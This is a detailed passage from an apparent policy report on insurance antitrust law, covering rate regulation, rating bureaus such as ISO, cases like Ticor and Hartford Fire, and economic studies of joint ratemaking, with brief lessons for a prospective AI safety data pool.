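States differ most in how closely they control prices. Under prior approval, an insurer must wait for the regulator's consent before it uses a rate. Under file and use, it submits the rate first and can then start charging it, and under use and file it can start charging before it submits anything. State antitrust laws vary too, and some apply to insurers even where federal law does not. GAO compared five large states in 2005:

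| State | Property and casualty rates | Insurance exemption in state antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| California | Prior approval | Only for collecting past data, joint trending by rating organizations, and joint arrangements to keep insurance available |
| Illinois | Commercial: no filing. Personal: use and file | For activities that the insurance director regulates or state law permits |
| New Jersey | Commercial: use and file, unless there is no competition. Personal: prior approval | For activities that the commissioner supervises or state law authorizes |
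| New York | Personal auto: prior approval. Commercial liability: flexible within bands. Other: file and use | For activities under the state's code on property and casualty rates |
| Texas | File and use | No general exemption, only for activities that state or federal law requires |

Some states allow more cooperation than others. The Insurance Antitrust Handbook's chapter *Ratemaking and Rate Related Practices* notes that a few states still let rating organizations set complete prices, citing Arizona's law on workers' compensation. Other states require rates to be advisory, so insurers may not agree to use them. Oregon forbids insurers to conspire to fix rates or adhere to them, except where its insurance code expressly allows it. But the code does allow rating organizations and insurers to cooperate in making rates.

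Insurance regulators sometimes object to low prices. Oregon, for example, prohibits rates so low that they endanger an insurer's solvency or would destroy competition. A cheap policy may be worthless if the insurer goes bankrupt before it can pay. States therefore have a reason to tolerate joint work on prices that would look suspicious in most industries.

### The state action doctrine

Even without the McCarran-Ferguson Act, some insurers could claim protection under the state action doctrine. Courts developed this doctrine for all industries. It exempts a state's own policies from the federal antitrust laws and, in some circumstances, also exempts companies that follow those policies.

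The doctrine dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California program controlling raisin marketing. The Supreme Court found no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court held that the doctrine protects private companies only if the state clearly expresses a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do.

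California failed the second requirement in the wine case because it enforced resale prices that private companies had chosen without checking whether they were reasonable. The Court ruled that a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" could not turn private price fixing into public policy. It later decided much of the *Ticor* case, which concerned title insurance prices, on the same requirement.

The state action doctrine requires active supervision, which demands more of regulators than the McCarran-Ferguson Act does. GAO explained that regulators must have the power to review the conduct and must use that power. If a regulator approves every filing without reading it, insurers may have the statutory exemption but should not count on the state action doctrine. Illinois did not require commercial insurers to file their rates.

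The first requirement could also be a problem. GAO noted that if insurers set their final prices independently, it might be harder to show that the state meant to replace competition. The practice that leaves more room for competition could therefore have a weaker claim to state action immunity.

But unlike the statutory exemption, the doctrine does not require the conduct to be the business of insurance. A state could therefore, in principle, protect agreements like those with the Texas pharmacies if it clearly authorized and actively supervised them.

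GAO identified another possible protection, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which lets competitors petition the government together. Insurers might argue that a joint filing with a state regulator is a petition, but that argument would not obviously protect their later use of the loss costs.

### Past losses and future losses

When a court finds that the exemption applies, the case generally ends, so judges have rarely had to decide whether pooling would be legal without it. With few rulings to rely on, GAO asked lawyers, regulators, insurers and academics.

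Most experts thought that collecting historical losses "would likely not violate" federal antitrust law. Sharing these records may make the market more competitive by helping insurers price accurately, and it does not in itself fix a price. GAO also considered loss development unlikely to violate the law, although it warned that it was uncertain how a court would rule.

The experts were less confident about joint trending, partly because even an advisory loss cost sends insurers a strong signal about what to charge. Many legal experts thought the danger of collusion outweighed the gain in efficiency, while some thought joint trending helped competition overall. The Insurance Antitrust Handbook is firmer, concluding that some ratemaking and statistical functions of traditional rating organizations would violate the Sherman Act without an exemption.

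GAO presented these as predictions about what courts would do. For AI developers, they suggest that an exemption matters less for a pool's records of past events than for its joint forecasts.

The larger insurers that GAO consulted were generally less worried about losing the exemption than the smaller ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, repeal could leave the market with fewer competitors if courts then banned most cooperation and small insurers merged because they could no longer get enough data. However, the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review the antitrust laws, argued in 2007 against any immunity meant to stabilize prices for the sake of investment or solvency.

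### How legislators used the distinction

To avoid years of lawsuits over data pooling, legislators who wanted to cut back the exemption wrote safe harbors into their proposals for the activities that experts considered least dangerous.

California's Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, repealed the insurance exemption in the state's own antitrust law but kept safe harbors for certain activities. For a time, California barred joint trending in some lines of insurance, and New Jersey did the same for personal car insurance. State officials told GAO that too many other things were affecting the markets for this to be a fair test of how insurers manage without joint forecasts. By 2005, California's exemption covered joint trending by rating organizations again.

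Members of Congress proposed similar nationwide changes. According to LegiList's summary, a 2003–04 bill would have kept the exemption for historical losses and loss development but protected joint trending only during a transition period. Bills from 2009 on health and malpractice insurance would have allowed insurers to share historical losses only if doing so involved no "restraint of trade".

The Congressional Research Service called that last version a "semi-safe" harbor at best. It protects data sharing only if the sharing does not restrain trade, and such sharing is already legal and needs no protection. An insurer would still have to show that its data sharing did not restrain trade, which the provision was supposed to make unnecessary.

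### The health insurance reform of 2021

Congress narrowed the exemption in the *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020* (2021), which became law on January 13, 2021. The Act restored the federal antitrust laws for health insurance, including dental insurance. It did not affect life, property or casualty insurance.

Health insurers kept their exemption for agreements on four activities:

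- "to collect, compile, or disseminate historical loss data"
- "to determine a loss development factor applicable to historical loss data"
- "to perform actuarial services", if the agreement does not involve a restraint of trade
- "to develop or disseminate a standard insurance policy form", if the insurers do not agree to adhere to it or require others to.

The list closely follows the distinction GAO's experts drew, and it does not include trending. Health insurers might argue that a joint forecast is an actuarial service, but actuarial services are subject to the circular condition about restraint of trade. Congress did not attach that condition to historical losses or loss development, so they are better protected than they would have been under the 2009 bills.

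The Act's definitions here are narrow. Historical loss data means information about claims that insurers have paid and the reserves they hold for reported claims. The loss development factor adjusts those reserves to the amount that insurers will eventually pay. Actuaries usually also allow for claims that nobody has reported yet, and on a literal reading the Act does not clearly cover that adjustment.

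The Act leaves the four activities under the old McCarran-Ferguson rules, so they are exempt only if state law regulates them, and a boycott would still be illegal. Insurers may write a standard policy form together only if each remains free to use something else.

There is little evidence so far about how the change has worked. In July 2021, two of its Senate sponsors, Patrick Leahy and Steve Daines, asked the FTC and the Justice Department what they had done to enforce it (American Hospital Association, 2021).

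The exemption for property and casualty insurance has stayed in place. Congress amended the section of the U.S. Code titled *Suspension until June 30, 1948, of application of certain Federal laws* in 2021, and the August 2025 version showed no later change. The U.S. House of Representatives' *McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act* (2026), a bill from January 2026, has the stated purpose of abolishing the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury, though its title might suggest a wider exemption. *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Restore State Authority Over Insurance*, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn in August 2026, announced a Senate bill that would also abolish the Federal Insurance Office.

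## Where did cooperation through rating bureaus become collusion?

Some rating bureaus forced their members to charge common prices, and some relied on regulators who approved those prices without examining them. Authorities have also accused insurers of using shared organizations to reduce coverage, exchange confidential prices or keep out competitors. Several of these cases ended in findings against the insurers, but others ended in settlements that left the facts in dispute.

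### Enforced prices

Insurers began fixing prices together early. J. Robert Hunter (2006), then director of insurance at the Consumer Federation of America, told the Senate that local associations formed in 1819 to control price competition. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, created in 1866, tried to do the same nationally, and states responded with laws against such agreements.

An agreement on price is hard to keep because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. If the bureau's price for insuring a warehouse is $1,000 and one member can profitably charge $900, that member can take customers from every insurer that charges the agreed price.

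The early cartels' stamping offices dealt with this problem by checking members' policies. An office that saw the $900 policy would know which member had broken the agreement. According to Thompson, the cartels also sold their services only as a package, so an insurer could not get the statistics without the prices.

After 1945, state regulation helped bureaus enforce their prices. Every state adopted some form of rate regulation so that its insurers would qualify for the federal exemption. Once a regulator had approved a bureau's price, a member that wanted to charge less typically had to file for a deviation and justify it to the state. The insurer with the $900 price might now be breaking the law if it charged that price without permission.

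Danzon concluded that bureaus in these years "probably were effective cartelizing agencies", but did not estimate how much they raised prices. This concession is somewhat more credible because Danzon was arguing against repeal of the exemption. The exemption let bureaus suppress competition this way without breaking federal antitrust law.

Danzon thought competition had increased by the 1970s. Many states had relaxed their rate laws, and insurers that sold directly to customers had gained market share. Hunter agreed that bureaus had stopped requiring members to charge bureau rates, but said the last traces of the practice remained into the 1990s.

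They disagreed about whether optional figures can still hold prices up. Hunter said that if an insurer told ISO what allowance it wanted for expenses and profit, ISO would file a multiplier for that insurer. An insurer that needs 30 percent of its premium for expenses and profit would multiply the loss cost by about 1.43. If many insurers choose the same multiplier, they will charge the same base price even though nobody requires it.

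Hunter estimated that repealing the exemption would save customers at least 10 percent of their premiums, or about $45 billion a year. Danzon had predicted the opposite, reasoning that insurers afraid of lawsuits would share less data and small insurers would leave the market. Neither prediction has been tested directly in property and casualty insurance, where the exemption remains.

### Nominal supervision

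Title insurers set common fees through state-licensed bureaus, and the states barely reviewed those fees. Title insurance protects a buyer or lender against defects in a property's ownership record, such as a forged deed. Before selling a policy, the insurer searches the public records and excludes any defects it finds from coverage.

*FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1992) involved five title insurers that together had 57 percent of the industry's $1.35 billion in revenue in 1982. In 1985, the FTC charged them with fixing their fees for searches and examinations, but it did not challenge their common rates for insuring the risk itself. An administrative law judge found that the companies had fixed the fees, and rejected their claim to the McCarran-Ferguson exemption.

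The judge found no evidence that the bureaus were pooling information about risk. The bureaus based their fees on profitability studies that focused on search costs, and members charged the same fee even if some could do the work for less. Scarce data is a weak reason to set search fees jointly, because a company can see what its own searches cost.

Four states were still in dispute when the case reached the Supreme Court. All four used a "negative option" system, in which the bureau filed its rates and they took effect unless the state rejected them within a set period, such as 30 days. The FTC conceded that the states had clearly authorized joint rates. The remaining question was whether the states had actively supervised those rates, as the state action doctrine requires.

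| State | Powers and duties of the regulator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Could audit the bureau and hold hearings, but never did | Approved a 1966 increase with no evidence that the bureau had supplied the extra information requested. An official reviewed a 20 percent increase in 1981 but said he lacked authority to question expenses he thought high |
| Wisconsin | Had to examine the bureau regularly, but never did | Approved a 1971 filing whose supporting evidence arrived in 1978. Checked the data behind an 11 percent increase in 1981 but not the insurers' expenses. Gave a 1982 increase a cursory reading |
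| Arizona | Had to examine the bureau every five years, but did not | Announced an investigation in 1980 and never carried it out. The bureau made no major filings |
| Montana | Could reject filings | Let a 1983 filing take effect at once on the understanding that more profit data would follow. No evidence showed that it did |

An appeals court had ruled for the companies in all four states, reasoning that a state program with staff, funding and legal powers generally provided enough supervision for immunity. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace a decision by the state. It denied immunity in Wisconsin and Montana and told the appeals court to reconsider Connecticut and Arizona.

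The Court wanted evidence that the state had played a substantial part in deciding the price, whether or not it had decided well. The ruling does not require regulators to check every figure. The Court said it was not questioning systems in which regulators use sampling or set a rate of return, or in which supervision occasionally lapses.

Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had asked the Court to reject the companies' broad view of immunity. The Court agreed that this view would limit the states' freedom, because they could hardly regulate an industry without also shielding it from antitrust law.

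Many private lawsuits for treble damages led the companies to abandon all their bureaus between 1981 and 1985, before the FTC filed its complaint. The case continued because nothing prevented the companies from restarting them.

### Control of policy terms

Insurers can also restrict competition by agreeing on what their policies cover. If they all stop covering pollution without lowering their prices, customers pay the same amount for less coverage.

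The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al* (1993) concerned commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses and other organizations against claims by third parties. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs alleged that insurers and reinsurers had conspired to reduce this coverage. As in the St. Paul case, the Court ruled before any trial, so what follows is the plaintiffs' account.

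ISO was then an association of about 1,400 insurers, and most general liability policies in the United States used its forms. Most members could not afford to keep using a form if ISO stopped supplying data and rating information for it, so ISO's decisions could determine what coverage customers could buy.

In December 1983, ISO's board approved two new forms, known as the 1984 forms. Hartford and Allstate had wanted tighter terms, but majorities in the relevant committees had rejected their proposals. The complaints described four changes that some or all of the defendants wanted:

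- Policies would cover claims made while they were in force instead of accidents in that period, the same change St. Paul had imposed on doctors in Rhode Island.
- Claims-made policies would have a retroactive date and exclude accidents before it.
- Policies would no longer cover sudden and accidental pollution.
- Legal defense costs would count against the policy's limit. If a customer had a $1 million limit and its defense cost $300,000, only $700,000 would be left for the claim itself.

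After losing in committee, Hartford allegedly went to General Re, the largest American reinsurer, in March 1984. General Re took the matter to its trade association, which told ISO that its members would not reinsure coverage written on the new forms. Four large insurers, including Hartford and Allstate, also encouraged reinsurers in London to withhold their support.

ISO then invited reinsurers to address its executive committee for the first time. They said there would be no reinsurance unless the forms changed. The committee added a retroactive date to the claims-made form and removed pollution coverage from both forms. It kept the traditional type of policy and did not limit defense costs. After most of the states whose approval was needed had approved the revised forms, ISO stopped supporting its 1973 form.

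If this account is right, ISO's committees resisted the changes until companies that its members depended on jointly threatened them. A majority vote offered little protection against such pressure.

#### Agreeing on terms and boycotting

The plaintiffs did not contest that the agreements concerned the business of insurance, so their case depended largely on whether the reinsurers had organized a boycott. The Supreme Court adopted a narrow definition by five votes to four. Under that definition, competitors who jointly refuse a transaction until they get the terms they want in it are boycotting only if they also refuse unrelated transactions to put pressure on the target.

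Justice Scalia illustrated the difference between agreeing on terms and boycotting with the example of Charles Boycott, the English land agent in Ireland after whom boycotts are named. If Boycott's tenants had only refused to renew their leases until he lowered the rent, they would have been agreeing on terms. It was a boycott because local people also refused to work for him or sell him food, which had nothing to do with the leases.

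Example – Two threats by reinsurers

If a group of reinsurers tells an insurer that they will not reinsure any policy that covers pollution, they are agreeing on terms, because a policy's coverage determines the risk they would take on. If they say they will also stop reinsuring the insurer's other policies, which exclude pollution, they may be organizing a boycott. They might still have a defense if the insurer's pollution business made its other policies riskier to reinsure.

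Most of the claims survived because the complaints could be read to allege the broader kind of threat, such as some reinsurers' alleged threats to stop doing any business with American insurers that used the traditional policy. The Court found no boycott in a separate claim about the joint drafting of forms for excess and umbrella insurance, which provides coverage above the limits of other policies. It allowed claims against the London reinsurers to continue because British law permitted their conduct but did not require it.

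This distinction helps only companies that have an exemption. Scalia noted that outside the exempted field of insurance, joint agreements on contract terms are as unlawful as boycotts. The Court had earlier condemned film distributors for agreeing to license their films only on standard terms. AI developers who jointly insisted on the same contract terms could therefore face an antitrust claim even if they never refused to do unrelated business.

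#### The settlement

The parties settled before trial for $36 million. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (1995), the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. The money went mainly to services for local governments and other public bodies, which had struggled to find coverage:

- $21 million created the Public Entity Risk Institute. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, describes it as a nonprofit that offers training and technical help with managing risk.
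- $5.2 million paid for a database of public bodies' risks.
- $9.8 million, plus interest, covered the plaintiffs' legal costs.

For five years, the settlement also barred six companies, including Hartford, Allstate and General Re, from taking part in ISO's decisions about its general liability forms, though they could still propose changes and express their own views. Staff of the American reinsurers' association had to stay out of ISO meetings where the forms were considered. The London reinsurers could not agree among themselves to withhold reinsurance to force insurers to limit pollution coverage. ISO agreed to a new structure, including a board with a majority of non-insurers.

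Nobody established whether the alleged conspiracy had caused the liability insurance crisis of the mid-1980s. Premiums for general liability insurance grew by more than 70 percent a year between 1984 and 1986, and some customers could not find coverage. The states blamed the insurers, who blamed lawsuits and expensive court judgments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers End Antitrust Suit for $36 Million* (1994). Danzon largely agreed with the insurers but said falling interest rates had also played a part, and called the charge of price fixing unproven.

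Consumer advocates later made similar accusations about home insurance. Hunter told the Senate in 2007 that many insurers had adopted an ISO clause at the same time, and that it hurt victims of Hurricane Katrina. Insurers could use the clause to refuse to pay even for wind damage if a flood followed. But insurers can choose the same optional wording without agreeing with each other to use it, and Hunter's testimony is not a legal finding.

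### Exchange through a consultant

Competitors may break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In July 2000, the Italian competition authority fined nearly forty motor insurers a total of about 700 billion lire (€360 million). The case centered on an information exchange that the consulting firm RC Log ran for them.

Italian insurers had been free to set their own motor premiums only since 1994. The law required drivers to buy liability insurance, so they could not drop it when prices rose. The insurers sent RC Log detailed information about premiums, discounts, contract terms, claims and distribution costs. RC Log organized this information and circulated the results, which an insurer could use to follow what individual competitors were doing.

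Suppose an insurer is thinking of raising its premium for one type of driver from €500 to €550. If it acts alone, it may lose customers. But if it can see that its main competitors have already raised theirs to €550 and cut their discounts, it can follow them with much less risk. An average of past claims would help it estimate its costs without revealing its competitors' prices or discounts.

The insurers appealed, but the regional administrative court for Lazio upheld the authority's central finding on the exchange, as did Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, in 2002. An outside consultant can keep competitors from seeing each other's data, but using one did not protect the insurers because RC Log passed on information they should not have had.

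Customers also sued to recover part of what they had paid. In *Manfredi*, a group of these cases, the European Court of Justice held in 2006 that anyone harmed by a prohibited agreement can claim compensation if they show that it caused their loss. The authority's decision did not by itself settle how much any particular driver had overpaid.

### Exclusion

A shared body can also harm companies that it keeps out. An early American case involved the Insurance Board of Cleveland, an association of 452 insurance agents who handled about 85 percent of the fire insurance in the area. Hansen described the Justice Department's complaint that the board used its rules to boycott several kinds of outsider, including:

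- agents and companies that were not members
- insurers that deviated from the usual rates or returned part of the premium to customers
- mutual insurers
- insurers that sold directly to the public through branch offices.

In 1956, a federal court held that the rule against direct sellers was an unreasonable restraint of competition. The Department had wanted the court to condemn all the rules automatically, but the court refused and examined their purposes and effects. It thought the board could reasonably limit membership to agents who worked only for stock companies, because the board existed to promote that kind of business.

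A membership rule causes more trouble when outsiders need something only members can get. Insurance Ireland, a trade association, runs Insurance Link, a database in which insurers share records of past claims. They use it to detect fraud and check what customers tell them. For example, an insurer can see whether someone claiming for a neck injury has already claimed for the same injury elsewhere.

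The European Commission opened an investigation in 2019 and sent Insurance Ireland formal objections in 2021. The Commission's preliminary view was that, since at least 2009, the association had arbitrarily delayed or in practice denied access to companies with a legitimate reason to use the database. Without access, a new motor insurer would be worse at detecting fraud and have higher costs than its established competitors. Drivers might then have fewer insurers to choose from and pay more.

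The Commission closed the case in 2022 by accepting binding commitments. Insurance Ireland agreed to open the database to companies outside the association, under objective and transparent criteria. The Commission imposed no fine and did not reach a final decision that Insurance Ireland had broken the law.

The Commission did not object to the sharing itself, and exclusion did more harm because the data was useful. An AI safety pool could cause the same problem. If its members learned how to prevent a dangerous failure, a small developer that could not join would have a less safe product and a harder time competing.

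### Warning signs

The evidence is firmest for the title insurers and the Italian motor insurers, because authorities made findings against them after an investigation. The claims in *Hartford Fire* and the Insurance Ireland case never received a final ruling on the facts. Even so, the same features appear repeatedly in these disputes:

- Binding outputs: Members have to use the shared body's prices or terms, as they did under the stamping offices. A formally optional form can have a similar effect if the body withdraws support for the alternatives.
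- Firm-level or forward-looking data: Members can see each other's individual figures, especially on prices and discounts, or learn what competitors plan to do next.
- Control by insurers: Companies with a commercial interest in the result decide what the body produces. In *Hartford Fire*, the alleged pressure also came from reinsurers that ISO's members depended on.
- Punishment of outsiders: Members refuse to deal with companies that stay out or charge less, as prosecutors alleged in *South-Eastern Underwriters*. Unjustified delays in granting access to useful data can also shut out competitors.
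- Weak supervision: A regulator has the power to object but does not examine what it approves. After 1945, approval could even make matters worse by giving a bureau's price the force of law.

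## Which guardrails worked, and what is the evidence?

Between 1971 and 1997, ISO dropped most of the practices that had let rating bureaus control prices. Economists have found little sign that its figures raised car insurance prices, but most of their data predates the largest changes. The evidence that property and casualty insurance is competitive is much stronger than the evidence that any particular rule made it so.

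### How ISO changed

Six rating bureaus and service organizations merged to form ISO in 1971. It then changed in stages:

| Date | Change | Earlier practice it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Insurers do not have to use ISO's rates, rules or forms | Bureaus made members charge their prices |
| By the early 1980s | Insurers can buy services separately | Bureaus sold statistics and prices as one package |
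| 1989–90 | Loss costs replace advisory rates | Bureaus built standard expenses and profit into a suggested price |
| 1994 | Insurers give up control and stop deciding what ISO issues | Competitors chose the figures and policy wording together |
| 1997 | ISO becomes a for-profit corporation | Insurers ran the organization as its members |

ISO's by-laws made its rates optional and also barred it from opposing an insurer's own rate filing, even where state law would have allowed it to, according to *The Role of Collective Pricing in Auto Insurance* (Eisenach 1985), a report for the FTC's Bureau of Economics. If a member wanted to charge a different rate, ISO had to submit that filing on the member's behalf. Earlier bureaus could oppose insurers' own filings before the regulator, including those of non-members.

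Even so, it was easier for an insurer to use ISO's advisory rates than to set its own. In many states, it could adopt the advisory rates just by notifying the regulator, but it had to supply its own data to charge a different price.

Older bureaus could also require a company that wanted to subscribe for one line of insurance to subscribe for all of them. ISO let insurers choose by line, service and state, so a company could buy the statistics without the rate filings. The company still had to pay a basic fee, and ISO bundled some services.

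#### From advisory rates to loss costs

ISO first switched to loss costs in Illinois, where insurers may have lost their antitrust exemption. The state let its rating law lapse in August 1971 and did not replace it until June 1972. The new law licensed organizations to compile statistics but did not mention joint ratemaking, so ISO supplied only loss costs there, without expenses or profit. By the mid-1980s it was doing the same for car insurance in 26 states.

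The *Los Angeles Times* article "State Limits Use of ISO Advisory Rate by Insurers" reported that California's insurance commissioner had barred recommended rates starting in January 1988 but still allowed loss costs. ISO decided to make the change nationally in 1989. Hunter said the bureaus stopped preparing full rates because state attorneys general had sued them.

In the filings that Eisenach examined, the advisory rates always included 33.5 percent of the premium for expenses and profit: 20 percent for selling costs, 8.5 percent for general expenses and 5 percent for profit. ISO based the figure for selling costs on companies that used independent agents, and those companies spent more than average. The profit figure dated from a 1921 report by insurance regulators and was well above what insurers actually earned. An efficient insurer that adopted the advisory rate would therefore charge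 its customers for costs it did not have.

However, an insurer that knew the allowances could calculate the advisory rate itself. Dividing the $275.63 loss cost from the earlier example by 0.665 gives about $414, before any adjustment for state taxes. The insurer could also look at the full rates ISO still published in neighboring states, until ISO stopped publishing them everywhere.

#### Who made the decisions

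Committees of insurers originally oversaw ISO's actuaries. One set the actuarial guidelines, and in many states another met in private to review the staff's proposed car insurance rates, though regulators could see the minutes. The committees could have had considerable influence, because forecasting depended heavily on judgment. In virtually every filing that Eisenach checked, ISO had replaced a factor from its formula with a figure based on judgment.

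Accounts differ on when the committees lost this power. Thompson said that insurers stopped deciding loss costs, rules and forms in 1994. A state examination of ISO, published by the Alaska Department of Commerce, found that ISO had handed all decisions about rates to its staff by 1989. If the examination is right, the 1994 change mattered mainly for policy forms and rules. These were the subject of the *Hartford Fire* case, which ISO was then settling.

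After ISO became a for-profit corporation, insurers could own shares with very limited voting rights, which let them elect three directors and vote on major changes such as a merger. GAO counted 14 directors in 2005, and Thompson counted 11 a year later, so insurers elected a minority of the board by either count.

Insurers were still ISO's customers, and customers can influence a company they do not own. Hunter gave the example of Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which sells hurricane models to insurers. In 2006 it replaced a long-term average of hurricane activity with a five-year outlook. The change raised expected losses by an average of 40 percent across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast. RMS itself reported that it had consulted insurers about the period to use.

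Hunter called this collusive pricing and argued that RMS would have lost business to other modelers if it had refused. RMS said the science supported the higher figures. Hunter cited no court finding against RMS, so the case does not establish collusion, but it shows that outside ownership cannot be the only protection.

### Rules for meetings and data

ISO still hosts panels at which insurers advise it on its services. Thompson described the rules for them in 2006:

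- The insurers who attend have no power to make decisions.
- They may not discuss any insurer's policies or intentions.
- They may not discuss insurers' rates or loss cost levels, or what ISO's own loss costs should be.
- ISO's lawyers attend every panel meeting.

ISO also keeps each insurer's records confidential. The statistics it releases with its loss costs help an insurer reach its own estimate, but only if the insurer has the staff to analyze them. A small company without that staff could still adopt ISO's figure unchanged.

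More recent documents suggest that the staff still make the decisions. PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2025) lists ISO notices from September 2025 about staff decisions on general liability loss costs. ISO also sent participating insurers preliminary figures for "advance planning", so competing insurers still receive the same early indication of where ISO expects costs to go.

It is hard to tell how well the meeting rules work. State regulators examine ISO's operations, but Thompson gave no figures on how often the lawyers had to stop a discussion.

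The rules also did not prevent ISO from selling information about prices. In the 1980s, its Premium Comparison Service showed insurers what other companies charged for a standard car insurance policy. The Maryland report for November 1983 covered ten companies that together held about two-thirds of the market.

ISO later asked the Justice Department to review a similar product, for comparing premiums, before launching it (Insurance Services Office, *Request for Business Review*, 1992). Such a review lets enforcers object before any competitor has seen the data. In 2006, Hunter was still objecting to an ISO service that tracked changes in renewal prices by county and class of customer, as often as every month.

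#### NCCI's different structure

Insurers kept more power at NCCI, where their representatives still held most board seats in 2005. According to GAO, rating organizations still added expenses, taxes and profit to produce full rates in some parts of workers' compensation, such as coverage for employers that cannot find a willing insurer.

Comparing NCCI and ISO is a weak test of whether insurers' control raises prices. States often regulate workers' compensation differently from other commercial insurance, so a difference in prices could come from the regulation instead of insurers' control. New Jersey and New York, for example, required prior approval of workers' compensation rates but not of most other commercial rates.

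### Two European designs

Britain's Office of Fair Trading set a numerical limit on price sharing in 2011. Motor insurers had been using a tool from the data company Experian to look up what their competitors charged through brokers, and the authority feared that this would help them coordinate. In response, the companies made binding commitments that the tool would show current prices only if it combined figures from at least five insurers, kept the insurers anonymous and used prices already in force in policies sold through brokers. The authority did not decide whether anyone had broken the law.

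Example – What an average reveals

Suppose five insurers charge an average of £500 for the same policy. One that charges £480 can work out that the other four charge £505 on average, but not what any one of them charges. If the average covered only two insurers, it would know that the other charges £520.

A minimum of five insurers is less protective if some of them already know each other's prices. If four of them pool what they know, they can calculate the fifth insurer's price.

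The European Union instead gave insurers an exemption with conditions attached. Under the last version, Commission Regulation 267/2010, insurers could jointly compile figures on past claims and study how outside events might affect future ones. The conditions for joint figures included:

- They could not identify any insurer or customer.
- They could not include an allowance for expenses or expected profit.
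- They had to state that they were not binding, and insurers could not agree to use only those figures.
- Any insurer could obtain them on reasonable and equal terms, even if it did not yet sell that type of insurance.

Most of these resemble ISO's rules. The condition on access went further than a promise that members may ignore the figures, because it also protected companies outside the group.

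The European exemption expired on March 31, 2017. The European Commission had decided that insurers no longer needed special rules because its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors already covered exchanges of data. Insurers can still compile joint statistics, but they now have to assess for themselves whether an arrangement complies with ordinary competition law.

### Did insurers follow ISO's prices?

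Economists have studied whether ISO's advisory rates worked as cartel prices. *Rating Bureaus in U.S. Property Liability Insurance Markets* (Danzon, 1983) compared two explanations for why insurers used rating bureaus.

In the cartel model, the bureau helps insurers keep prices high, and it needs a large share of the market to succeed. Large insurers would be the most likely to follow its rates, because they gain less from undercutting them than small insurers do. Insurers that depart from the rates would charge less. In the service model, the bureau saves insurers the cost of calculating rates themselves. Small insurers would use its rates most, and insurers that depart from them might charge more or less.

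Danzon relied on surveys of car insurance prices that others had carried out. In January 1976, the Justice Department collected quotes from 25 companies for nine standard policies in four areas of each of three states:

| State | Did rates need prior approval? | Quotes that differed from the bureau rate | Share of those that were higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 98% | 34% |
| New Jersey | Yes | 55% | 40% |
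| Pennsylvania | Yes | 62% | 41% |

Most of the insurers that departed from bureau rates were large. In a separate survey of the ten largest car insurers in every state between 1974 and 1976, on average fewer than one of the ten used ISO's rates.

Danzon later concluded that the evidence fitted the service model much better. Where data was available, insurers that charged ISO's rates typically had less than 30 percent of the car insurance market. This is good evidence against a simple cartel in which most insurers charge the same price.

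One reason for caution is that the Alliance of American Insurers, an industry group, paid for part of the 1983 study. The higher prices are also ambiguous, since an insurer might charge more than ISO's rate because its customers are riskier. Danzon acknowledged that the prediction about lower prices holds only if insurers sell the same product and have the same costs.

A bureau's rate can also influence an insurer that doesn't charge it. The Justice Department did not count an insurer as independent if it always charged a set percentage above or below the bureau rate. Danzon thought this was a mistake, since any price cut undermines a cartel.

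Example – Undercutting the bureau but following its increases

Suppose an insurer always charges 10 percent less than the bureau's rate. When that rate rises from $300 to $330, the insurer's price rises from $270 to $297. Its customers still pay less than the bureau's rate, but their price rises by the same 10 percent.

The insurer is competing on price, but the bureau still determines when its price changes and by how much. The number of insurers that departed from the bureau rate therefore shows that they were free to do so, but not how much that rate affected their prices.

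#### What happened when New York relaxed its rules

New York stopped requiring prior approval in January 1970. Among the 30 largest insurers, the share of home insurance premiums charged at rates other than the bureau's rose from 24.7 percent in 1969 to 78.9 percent in 1972, and the share for car liability insurance rose from 38.3 percent to 50.6 percent.

This suggests that many insurers had wanted to depart from the bureau's rates but the approval rules had held them back. However, ISO and its non-adherence policy began in 1971, midway through the period, so we cannot use the figures to separate the effect of the new law from that of ISO's policy. The figures also do not show whether customers paid less.

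The economist Paul Joskow, who first published the New York figures, believed that bureaus and regulators together had kept "at least moderate cartel control" of prices. Danzon replied that insurers in California had often followed bureau rates even though no regulator had to approve them. In 1967, bureau rates still accounted for about half of car liability premiums there. Insurers may have used them because they were cheap and convenient.

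### Did loss costs work better than advisory rates?

Eisenach came closest to testing a specific guardrail. In the early 1980s, ISO published full advisory rates for car insurance in some states and only loss costs in others. If published rates helped insurers collude, premiums should have been higher in the states with full rates, after allowing for other differences.

The study had three parts. Eisenach first measured how concentrated each state's market was, then repeated the calculation as if all the insurers affiliated with ISO were a single company. The industry was not very concentrated by the first measure, but in some states the second figure was high enough to be a concern if those insurers had really acted together.

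Eisenach next compared insurers' prices with ISO's. Insurers followed ISO more closely in states where it published full rates rather than only loss costs, and in states where regulators had to approve rates in advance. But even in those states, adherence was not widespread.

Eisenach estimated how premiums and losses per insured car varied with the type of figures ISO published, the number of insurers affiliated with it, and each state's regulation, risks, and economic conditions. Collective ratemaking alone had no statistically significant effect on premiums or losses in any version of the analysis.

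Together, the results suggest that loss costs made insurers somewhat more independent but did not noticeably change what customers paid. This may be because competition was already keeping prices down, or because insurers in the loss cost states could still work out ISO's full rate.

The comparison was also imperfect because ISO had not chosen the loss cost states at random. By 1983, its policy was to use loss costs wherever regulators did not require prior approval. The loss cost states therefore tended to have looser price regulation, which makes it harder to separate the effect of loss costs from that of regulation. Eisenach warned that the measures of collective ratemaking were fairly crude, so the study could have missed a modest effect on prices.

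The study found just as little evidence that joint ratemaking saved money compared with pooling loss data alone. Eisenach thought that insurers had good reason to pool losses and do research together, but was less convinced that they needed to develop or trend the figures jointly. If they didn't need to, ISO could give up advisory rates and keep most of the pool's benefit.

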